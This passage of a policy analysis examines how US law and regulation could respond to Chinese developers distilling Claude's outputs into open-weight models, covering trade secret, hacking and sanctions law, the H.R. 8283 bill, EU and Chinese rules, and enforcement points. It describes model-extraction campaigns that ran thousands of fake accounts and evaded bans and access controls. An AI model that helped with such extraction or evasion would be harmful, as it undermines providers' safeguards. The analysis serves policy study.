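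American courts disagree about when a contract can restrict copying that copyright law does not. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence against a customer who had copied a telephone directory that nobody could copyright. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken the site's terms by copying lyrics, to which Genius did not own the rights. A clause against training competing models resembles a private copyright, and Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less willing to enforce it than a clause against harmful uses.

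Copyright gives Anthropic almost no legal ground for a restriction. US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and nobody at Anthropic writes Claude's answers. Anthropic's terms also assign whatever rights it has in the answers to customers who comply with the terms. Moonshot could also make the argument Anthropic used in 2025 to persuade a judge that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

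Without a copyright, Anthropic also lacks the quickest tool against a hosting platform, the takedown notice. Platforms usually obey these notices because doing so protects them from liability for their users' infringements. Meta sent some in 2023 after LLaMA's weights leaked, but no court ruled on whether Meta had a copyright in the weights.

Liability under trade-secret law depends on how somebody got the information. The federal statute treats misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, but not reverse engineering. So a developer that studied Claude's answers through an honest account would probably be safe, but one that used thousands of false identities might not be.

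The most useful precedent for Anthropic is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife ran a public website that gave life insurance quotes from a private database, and a competitor used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them. Each quote was public, but the appeals court held that taking so many could still amount to stealing the database. Anthropic could make the same argument about millions of exchanges with Claude. The comparison is imperfect because collecting enough quotes reproduces the database, but Claude's weights can't be reproduced from its answers. Anthropic would therefore have to convince a court that the model's abilities are themselves a secret.

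A trade-secret claim can in principle be brought against later recipients who know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained the secret improperly. After the White House's public accusations, an American company might find it hard to claim ignorance about K3. But information that anyone can download is no longer secret, which probably protects people who downloaded the weights after Moonshot published them.

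Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, also depends on access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Act by searching a database for a corrupt purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. By that reasoning, a paying customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers has broken a contract but not the Act. A laboratory that comes back under new names after Anthropic has blocked it is at greater legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company violated the Act when it kept collecting data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network address.

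Unlike these claims, a negligence claim would depend on whether the new model is dangerous. A victim of an attack that used the model could sue the developer for negligence in publishing the weights, though Mishcon de Reya notes that there is no precedent. The victim would have to show that the developer should have foreseen the attack, and that the attacker could not have carried it out as easily with another model.

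| Claim | Who could sue | Whom | Does it reach someone who only downloads the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | the closed model's owner | the account holder | no |
| Copyright | probably nobody | | no |
| Trade secret | the closed model's owner | a developer that obtained the outputs by deception | probably not, once the weights are public |
| Computer access | the closed model's owner | whoever got round the blocks | no |
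| Negligence | the victim of an attack | the developer, perhaps the hosting platform | only if the downloader caused the harm |

If Anthropic won, a court could order Moonshot to delete the model as well as pay damages. American regulators have already made companies destroy models because of how they were trained. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled with the Federal Trade Commission and agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos without proper consent. A similar order would bind Moonshot but not the thousands of people who already have copies.

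In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, Maldonado writes that the computer-access and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against coordinated, state-linked copying. IAPS wants Congress to declare that such copying counts as significant theft of trade secrets. That would settle by statute the hardest question in the trade-secret claim and help make sanctions available under a 2022 law on the theft of American intellectual property.

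### Licences that follow a model's descendants

An owner that publishes its own weights can write conditions for later models into the licence. Google and Meta have both done this, but Google's conditions are much broader.

Google's terms for Gemma 3 and earlier versions define a "model derivative" to include any model trained on Gemma's outputs to make it perform like Gemma. Anyone who passes such a model on to others must include Google's terms and bind the recipients to Google's list of prohibited uses. Meta's Llama 4 licence only requires a developer who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to begin the model's name with "Llama".

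| | Gemma 3 terms | Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned from the weights | pass on the terms and the prohibited uses | pass on the licence, display "Built with Llama", begin the name with "Llama" |
| Model trained only on the outputs | the same duties | begin the name with "Llama" |

Meta and Google have both loosened their conditions. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using outputs to improve any other large language model, but Meta dropped that rule with Llama 3.1. Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has no clause about student models.

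These clauses require each distributor to bind the next recipient, but they solve the problem of the programmer in Ohio only if every distributor complies. If one leaves the terms out, the next recipient has agreed to nothing, and Google could stop that person only if it owned a copyright in the weights, which Henderson and Lemley doubt. Someone who finds Gemma's answers on a web page and trains on them hasn't agreed to anything either.

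Owners also seem reluctant to enforce the clauses. In January 2025 DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model built on Llama 3.3. Its name does not begin with "Llama", although the Llama 3.3 licence required this, and Meta is not known to have sued.

### The White House memo

The White House memo NSTM-4 of April 2026 was the American government's first formal response to distillation by Chinese companies. According to Just Security, it committed the administration to telling AI companies which foreign actors were distilling their models and how, helping the companies coordinate their defences, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

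The memo also accepts that distillation has legitimate uses, including developing open-weight models. IAPS objects that the memo doesn't specify which legal powers the government would use against the distillers or include a plan for enforcement. A memo of this kind can direct officials to use their existing powers, but it cannot make distillation illegal or give anyone the authority to stop a release.

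### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has a bill that would go further. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, on 15 April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, to replicate, develop, train or improve another model, when the querying does any one of three things:

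1. It gets round technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
3. It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the outputs to train or improve another model.

Officials could infer the purpose of queries from their volume, their concentration on particular abilities, the coordination of several accounts, or how closely their timing matches the development of another model. Anthropic used nearly the same signs to identify the Chinese campaigns. The bill does not require proof that the outputs went into a particular model.

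The third condition does not require deception. Maldonado objects that federal sanctions should not depend on terms of service, because these are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid much harmless conduct. She would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which is close to the rule against deceptive access discussed earlier.

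The bill's definition of an "entity of concern" strengthens this objection. Companies based in China or Russia qualify, and so does any other foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. Read literally, that covers a university group in Toronto that repeated the Alpaca project through an honestly opened account, if the terms forbade the training. The Stanford students who built Alpaca would be exempt if they were American, and so would xAI. The Toronto group would have to rely on the government using its discretion not to act against it.

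The bill may also miss some of the copying it is meant to stop. It covers foreign brokers who knowingly sell access to accounts, but exempts services that only help people in restricted countries reach the open internet. A broker who sells finished transcripts doesn't clearly fit this definition, and the buyer hasn't queried the closed model. The bill also doesn't cover a developer that trains on Kimi's outputs, because Kimi is not a closed model.

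#### From the assessment to sanctions

The procedure would run as follows, with the Commerce Department in charge. (The original text gave most of the job to the State Department, and the committee changed this.)

1. Within 180 days of the law's passage, officials work out which foreign entities have carried out extraction attacks or supplied the accounts for them. They also look for help from foreign governments.
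2. The government publishes an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those that have conducted or directed attacks in the past year. It can't reveal an AI company's confidential information without permission.
3. Within 210 days, a committee of several agencies votes on whether to add entities to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. A majority is enough.
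4. The President may also block the entities' property and prohibit transactions in it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute for dealing with foreign threats in a declared national emergency.

The President does not have to impose these sanctions. Just Security regards this as a strength, because a threat that can be withdrawn gives Chinese laboratories a reason to stop. Oddly, the required vote covers only companies identified after the first assessment is complete. The President could still sanction companies identified in that assessment, and the agencies can already add companies to the Entity List without the bill.

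Maldonado's other main worry is the public list, which she expects to rely mostly on what AI companies tell the government, without independent checks. The companies supplying that evidence compete with those on the list. She wants a public summary of the evidence behind each name. Just Security is more hopeful, arguing that regular reports to Congress would put on record some findings that officials normally keep to themselves, including how much distillation contributed to each laboratory's models. The bill calls for an assessment of the attacks' economic and security consequences, but doesn't specifically call for a measure of distillation's contribution.

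The bill punishes the firm that did the copying, but doesn't forbid anyone to publish, host or download a model. The Entity List controls what Americans send to a listed company, so it doesn't cover downloading the company's model. IEEPA sanctions could go further and restrict payments, hosting arrangements and licences. Just Security says they would raise "hard questions" for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would prohibit some currently legal dealings with sanctioned parties, but would probably affect very few people and companies.

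IAPS also proposes banning federal agencies from using any model developed by an entity of concern. That would restrict the models themselves, but only in the government's own use.

#### Status in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. In June Huizenga tried to attach its full text to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, so filing one does not put it in the defence bill.

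The House passed its defence bill in July, mostly along party lines, while the Senate's version was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). At that point, the AI measures expected in the Senate's version were three bills about chips (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

H.R. 8283 had apparently still not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. In October, members of both parties had proposed a milder bill that would have the standards agency NIST work on guidance for countering distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

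### Rules about release

A law that regulates release directly would not have to resolve the dispute over copying. Mishcon de Reya argues that a testing requirement based on a model's capability is easier to justify in law than a rule based on openness, because regulators generally focus on foreseeable risk and the likelihood of harm. The same reasoning counts against a rule based on whether a model was derived from a closed one. In the United States, the mandatory testing that Amodei proposed in July would need an act of Congress.

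#### The European Union

The EU already has something like a testing mandate. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act normally excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

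A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. If Moonshot trained K3 on 15 trillion tokens, the figure assumed earlier, K3 would cross the threshold if it used more than about 111 billion weights per token. That is only 4% of its 2.8 trillion, though very large models often do use just a small part of their weights at a time.

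Moonshot might not qualify for the open-source exemption in any case. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require large users to get a separate commercial agreement, and K3's licence requires one above its $20 million threshold.

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It does not require permission in advance, so a developer can run its own tests and then publish the model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models trained on Claude's outputs have the same duties as developers of other models of the same size.

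#### China

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

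If the final rules keep these provisions, K3 would be exempt because its weights are already public. A new Moonshot model that used a listed technology might need a licence before its weights went abroad, even if the process was quick. The Chinese government could then stop a release by a Chinese developer, which the US government cannot easily do. The draft is not aimed at models derived from American ones, and China could just as well use it to keep a valuable model at home as to block the release of a dangerous one.

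#### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The American government has already forced one powerful closed model off the market. Everyone lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when the Commerce Department put it under export controls. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic then argued on its own behalf much as the open-weights letter did in July.

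Export controls let the department require a licence before controlled technology goes abroad. Disclosing it to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. This may explain why an order about exports ended access for Americans too, since a provider can't easily check every user's nationality. If the order treated a hosted model's answers as exports, it stretched the law, because the department had previously said that letting foreigners use software remotely is not in itself an export of the software.

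The case is a weak precedent for open weights. The department's export regulations generally do not cover technology or software published for anyone to use, so an American developer could argue that putting weights on a public website takes them outside the rules. But the department can write exceptions to this exclusion. In 2020 it extended its controls to files for 3D-printing the main part of a gun, even when they are posted openly online. It could try the same with the weights of dangerous models, but the developer would probably challenge the rule as a restriction on speech.

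### Free speech and a ban on publishing weights

The closest American cases concern encryption programs, which the government used to treat as munitions. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method he had devised, and officials told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code is a form of expression and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule requiring official permission before someone can speak. *Bernstein* is influential but not binding, because the court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did.

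*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding in the four states covered by the appeals court that decided it. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and sent the case back to a lower court to weigh his rights against the government's interests.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than the source code in *Bernstein*, which a programmer wrote and other programmers could read. Nobody wrote K3's 2.8 trillion numbers one by one, and nobody can read them as an argument or a recipe. The *Bernstein* panel also stressed that it was not holding that all software is expressive. But researchers do learn from published weights, as the work on refusals showed, and scientists share data that no human wrote. No appeals court seems to have decided whether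 weights are speech.

Even if weights are speech, the government can restrict what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at the program's function. In such cases, the government has to show that the rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

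A ban on publishing models that had shown, in good tests, that they could help a novice make a biological weapon would have a fair chance of meeting that standard. If the government banned models derived from closed ones and defended the ban on safety grounds, it would have a poor chance, because a model's origin is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is. The government might do better by defending the ban as a deterrent to fraud, but it could deter fraud by punishing it instead.

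Procedure also matters. The *Bernstein* panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or judicial review. A law that made developers wait for a test result before publishing would be legally safer if it set the pass mark in advance, gave the testers a fixed number of weeks and let developers appeal quickly to a judge.

### A ban on using Chinese models

The government might instead stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model. An exemption in IEEPA, which seems the obvious power to use, could prevent this. Since 1988 Congress has barred the President from using the law to block trade in "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. A 1994 amendment extended the exemption to every format and means of transmission. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it when they blocked the Trump administration's orders against TikTok.

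No court has decided whether weights count as informational materials. There is a decent argument that a free download of K3 does, because it is a finished file that anyone can copy. Paying Moonshot to run the model is more like buying a service, and the Treasury Department has long read the exemption as covering only material that already exists in full. The exemption also leaves out items under certain export controls, and the government could argue that the most capable weights are among them. If downloads are exempt, the sanctions in H.R. 8283 would be subject to the same limit, because the President would impose them under IEEPA. The sanctions could then cost Moonshot its American customers without stopping Americans from downloading its models.

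The U.S. government has used emergency powers against foreign software before. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus programs in the United States. The government had a reason for the ban because Kaspersky's products had deep access to customers' computers and received updates from the company. That reason would not apply to an open-weight model running offline.

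Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a law, as it did with TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, mainly because the app could give China the personal data of 170 million Americans. A model running on an American company's own servers does not have to send anything to China. To defend a similar law against K3, the government would have to show some other danger, such as a backdoor or the model's skill at hacking, and explain why the ban should not also cover an American model that posed the same danger.

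## Enforcing a restriction once the weights can be copied

A company or a government could enforce a restriction at six points between Claude's servers and the customer of a product built on a derived model.

| Control point | Who could act | Main cost | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closed provider's accounts | Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals | Identity checks and wrongful bans for honest customers | New accounts send the same kinds of prompt |
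| Computing power for training | The Commerce Department, chip makers, data centres | Lost sales, and friction with the countries where the data centres stand | A developer releases a model too large for its known chips |
| The developer | The developer or its own government | A later or weaker release | The weights leak, or come out untested |
| The site that hosts the file | Hugging Face and similar sites | Checking uploads, and removing some models by mistake | The model reappears under another name or in another country |
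| The cloud that runs the model | Cloud companies and sellers of access by the token | Watching what customers do | Attackers rent the model elsewhere |
| The business that builds on it | The business, its customers, regulators | Rebuilding products | Companies stop saying what their models descend from |

A restriction is easiest to enforce before the weights are published, when it depends on a few providers, data centres and developers rather than on everyone who has a copy.

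### Before the weights are public

Amodei concedes that a provider can often identify the accounts involved only after substantial distillation has taken place, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of making 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, an average of about 1,160 per account. A busy programmer could make that many legitimately, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to identify early.

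Closing accounts doesn't work for long either. In the campaigns Anthropic described in February, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

A provider that defends itself well may push the copying onto its competitors. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs harder to copy. Anthropic could warn Google which accounts and methods to look for. But according to a Bloomberg report cited by Just Security, American AI companies were sharing little about distillation in April because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. In 2014 the Justice Department and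 the Federal Trade Commission resolved the same concern about cybersecurity by announcing that companies could share information on threats. They could make a similar announcement about distillation at almost no expense.

Governments can also restrict the supply of chips. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced American chips to some foreign data centres. The rule applies if a data centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which cites the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie.

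That limit should hamper training from scratch far more than distillation. If each H100 does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful calculations a second, 750 of them would need about 13 months to do the $10^{25}$ calculations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The same chips would need about 10 hours to fine-tune a model that uses 111 billion weights per token on 17 billion tokens of Claude's text, the figures assumed earlier. Reinforcement learning needs much more computing than fine-tuning, so the limit could slow it too. But a developer with a strong base model, such as Moonshot, could keep copying text from American models without exceeding the limit.

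Nobody can tell from a model's weights which chips trained it, so failures of chip controls are hard to prove. In July a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips for K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). KIberblick cites The Information's report that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to K3. The November rule was meant to close the loophole of renting chips abroad, so Moonshot may not have needed smuggled chips.

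The developer has the most complete control because it can choose not to publish the weights. In August, Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given that reason, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone who runs the weights privately can leave these off. The US government cannot directly make Z.ai wait, so it can only make waiting more attractive or persuade the Chinese government to require it.

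### After the weights are public

At half a byte per weight, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. It fits on a portable hard drive, and someone with a one-gigabit connection can download it in a little over three hours.

If 10,000 people have a copy of the weights and 99% of them obey an order to delete it, 100 copies remain, and any one of them could be used to replace all the deleted ones. The people who disobey are also more likely than average to be the ones the order was meant to stop. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta's takedown notices could get pages removed, but people kept passing the file around over file-sharing networks.

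A hosting site can still make a model harder to find. Hugging Face could take down K3's page, and many casual users would not look further. It could also block exact copies by their hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. But the hash changes if someone alters a single weight or saves the model in a more compact form. Fine-tuned versions are easy to find today because uploaders often state which model they started from, but they would stop if doing so got their uploads removed. Hugging Face also has no control over ModelScope, the similar site that Alibaba runs in China.

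The companies that would have to do this work have publicly opposed broad restrictions. Hugging Face and GitHub, which host files, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, which rent out the machines, all signed the July letter alongside Nvidia. They could obey a law they dislike, but a voluntary scheme would depend on companies that profit from the models' use.

Cloud companies have the best remaining control after publication, because few attackers can run a model as large as K3 privately. They could ask customers who use the most capable models for identification and look for signs of hacking. They seem to do little of this so far, since Epoch AI's Firefox experiment set off no safeguards at any provider. These checks also wouldn't prevent misuse of smaller models such as GLM-5.3 Flash, which runs on a desktop computer.

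Barring American businesses from using Chinese models would be the least useful measure against crime. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July post, *Our position on open-weights models*, that such a ban would do nothing about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Making companies such as Airbnb stop using Chinese models would be very unlikely to have stopped the PaperCut attacker, who ran hundreds of agents on a DeepSeek model. Supporters of a ban would have to defend it on the grounds that it could reduce Moonshot's income and protect American companies from a possible backdoor.

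### From Claude to Cursor

American companies already sell products built on Chinese weights. Cursor, a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. Harvey, a San Francisco company that makes AI for lawyers, built its first model, Tenet, on Kimi K3, as Chen (2026) reported in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*. (Chen writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that likes such stories, but the account draws on Harvey's own statements.)

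If Moonshot trained K2.5 partly on Claude's outputs, which is plausible but unproven, then Composer 2 descends from Claude too. Suppose a start-up trains a model partly on Composer 2's answers, and a second start-up trains on that model's answers. The shares below are invented.

| Model | How its developer made it | Share of fine-tuning text traceable to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot took half of the text from Claude | 50% |
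| Composer 2 | Cursor started from K2.5 and added the same amount of its own text | 25% |
| First start-up's model | A fifth of the text came from Composer 2 | 5% |
| Second start-up's model | A fifth of the text came from the first start-up's model | 1% |

A restriction with no threshold would cover all four models and every later model derived even slightly from them. If each model had ten direct descendants, the same four generations would contain 1,111 models. Suhail Doshi, who founded the analytics company Mixpanel, and Parker Conrad, who runs the payroll company Rippling, have objected that chains like this are endless. They are right about a rule based on ancestry alone. The Senate defence bill described earlier has this problem because its definition of "derivative models" covers both altered weights and distillation. Cursor's model would count because it has altered weights, and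 the first start-up's would arguably count as distillation.

A regulator could restrict only the first generation of derived models, which would cover K2.5 but exempt Cursor. Moonshot could easily evade that rule by training a throwaway model on Claude's answers, then training the next Kimi on the throwaway model's answers.

A minimum share would be harder to evade. At 10%, the restriction would stop with Composer 2. American export law already uses thresholds of this kind. A foreign product generally escapes US controls if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations. Customs lawyers can calculate that share because parts have prices, but training text has no price, and its volume is a poor guide to its value. The regulator would also need the training records of every company in the chain, and the last companies in it might not know that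 Claude was involved.

Computing power is easier to measure. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most small companies would fall below this threshold. It can settle who is responsible for a modified model, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from Claude.

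A restriction based on a company's conduct would stop much earlier in the chain. A rule against gaining access by deception, or knowingly buying what others took that way, would cover Moonshot and its brokers but not Cursor or the start-ups. If one of the later models might be dangerous, a capability threshold would cover it regardless of which models it was derived from. Neither rule would require anyone to trace Claude's text through four companies.

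### What sanctions would mean for Cursor and Harvey

Sanctions on Moonshot would affect Cursor and Harvey differently depending on which law the government used.

| What the American company wants to do | If Moonshot is on the Entity List | If the President blocks its property under IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running weights it has already downloaded | Allowed | Unclear, given the exemption for informational materials |
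| Pay Moonshot for access or a licence | Generally allowed, after checks | Forbidden without a Treasury licence |
| Send Moonshot controlled chips, software or technology | Needs a Commerce licence, which officials would probably refuse | Forbidden without a Treasury licence |
| Host the model under an agreement with Moonshot | Allowed in part, after checks | Forbidden without a Treasury licence |

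According to Just Security, an Entity Listing would still create a good deal of screening work for cloud companies and model platforms that have commercial ties to the listed laboratory or its affiliates.

Putting a company on the Entity List has little effect on the people who use its models, as the case of Z.ai shows. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Eighteen months later Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at its own servers, and Epoch AI bought some of the computing for its Firefox experiment from Z.ai. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to obtain American chips and other technology, and was never meant to stop such uses. Z.ai has since opened part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips.

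Blocking under IEEPA would hurt companies more, especially those that have obeyed Moonshot's licence. K3's licence requires large sellers to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and a blocking order would make it illegal to sign that agreement or pay Moonshot under it. A large American seller would then be unable to comply with the licence or easily get out of it, while a small company that owed Moonshot nothing might carry on as before.

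The Treasury could soften this with a general licence, which permits a whole class of dealings without individual applications. The licence might let companies keep using weights they downloaded before a certain date, as long as they pay Moonshot nothing, and give them several months to wind down existing contracts. Just Security recommends such measures. They would leave K3 in use, which makes sense if the purpose is to punish Moonshot rather than to get rid of the model.

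A blocking order on a laboratory automatically covers companies the laboratory owns at least half of, but not companies that only use its models. Cursor belongs to SpaceX, so blocking Moonshot would not also block Cursor.

### Threats and actions so far

The US government has threatened the Chinese developers more often than it has punished them. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 17 June 2026 that the administration held off because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing. Officials had already flagged these companies as security risks and had the power to list them. The main obstacle was diplomatic, so better evidence of distillation would not have removed it.

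In April 2026 the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. On 21 July the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions, as SiliconANGLE reported in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The administration backed away from its harsher options after the industry objected.

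The Commerce Department did act on chips. Besides the licensing rule of 19 November, it added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List later that month. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) says the department cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. The department did not say that any had done so, and it did not cite distillation. But according to The Business Times, the New York Times reported that one of the seven, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba, one of the accused developers.

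Chinese companies have got round such lists before. Just Security cites research by Kharon, a risk intelligence firm, which found that listed technology companies had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. A rule extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one would have closed this gap, but the US suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

Just Security proposes that the US government escalate in stages. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, then forbid American clouds to supply them with computing power for training and sanction the individuals and brokers involved, and finally block the laboratories' property if they continue. It would tell the laboratories in advance what they must do to have these measures lifted. The plan is better suited to changing a company's behaviour than to containing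 a model. Just Security also acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earth metals, for which the US has few substitutes.

Congress has meanwhile used political pressure, without passing a law, to obtain a cautious promise from one company that no sanction covers. On 20 November two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. It names Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. Cursor's developer told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, Faisal reports.

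### Why GLM-5.5 is late

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was behind schedule, and one said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. This is the best public evidence, though weak, that providers' defences have slowed a Chinese developer.

The same person blames the safeguards for part of the delay so far and expects the chip rule to cause a further one. By this account, Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule could push that into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of the original delay unless data centres had already begun to turn Chinese customers away.

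The size of GLM-5.5 may also have contributed. It has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model on which Z.ai built GLM-5.4, the stopgap it released on 23 November, and large training runs often overrun. Older chip controls may have contributed too. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames American chip curbs for delays across Chinese AI, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Tencent said in November that its next model would also be late. Better defences at Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to explain Tencent's delay, because neither Anthropic nor the US agencies named it as a distiller in September.

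Moonshot's case is similar but less advanced. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work. Its usual six-month gap between major releases could stretch to a year or more, but only if it lost all its overseas computing power. That would put the release of Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chip makers.

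The next year may show whether the defences against distillation or the chip restrictions matter more. If the defences do, the developers accused of distillation should fall further behind others with similar access to chips, and they should recover if Google's and Meta's models prove easy to copy. If the chip restrictions do, Tencent should suffer about as much as Z.ai. Both measures act before a model is published, and so far both seem to have caused developers more trouble than any threat against the finished models. They have not stopped progress, however, as Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November.

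### Who would bear the cost

A ban on the use of Chinese models would do the most harm to companies with no model of their own. Cursor can turn to the Grok models of its owner, SpaceX, with which it already works, but a start-up with ten employees would have to pay for a closed model or rebuild its product on another open one. Harry Godfrey, who directs the Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, called a ban on open models "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). He represents the companies that would lose from it, and American open models such as Amazon's Ergo would reduce the harm. But switching would cost money, and the best American open model is about three months behind the leading Chinese one.

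Even a narrower rule can burden small companies more, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If tracing a model's ancestry took $50,000 of lawyers' and engineers' time, a start-up with $1 million in revenue would spend 5% of its revenue, while a company with $1 billion would spend 0.005%. Mishcon de Reya warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and still not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. A restriction could exempt companies below a certain size, but a developer could then avoid it by passing its model through a small company first.

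Researchers would also need an exemption. Rawat and colleagues checked their test for distillation on models that others had openly trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and CAISI runs Chinese weights on its own servers to find out how dangerous they are. A ban on hosting or downloading such models would hinder the people who could show whether it was justified. A licence for approved laboratories would help CAISI, but researchers without an institution would probably either stop their work or ignore the rule.

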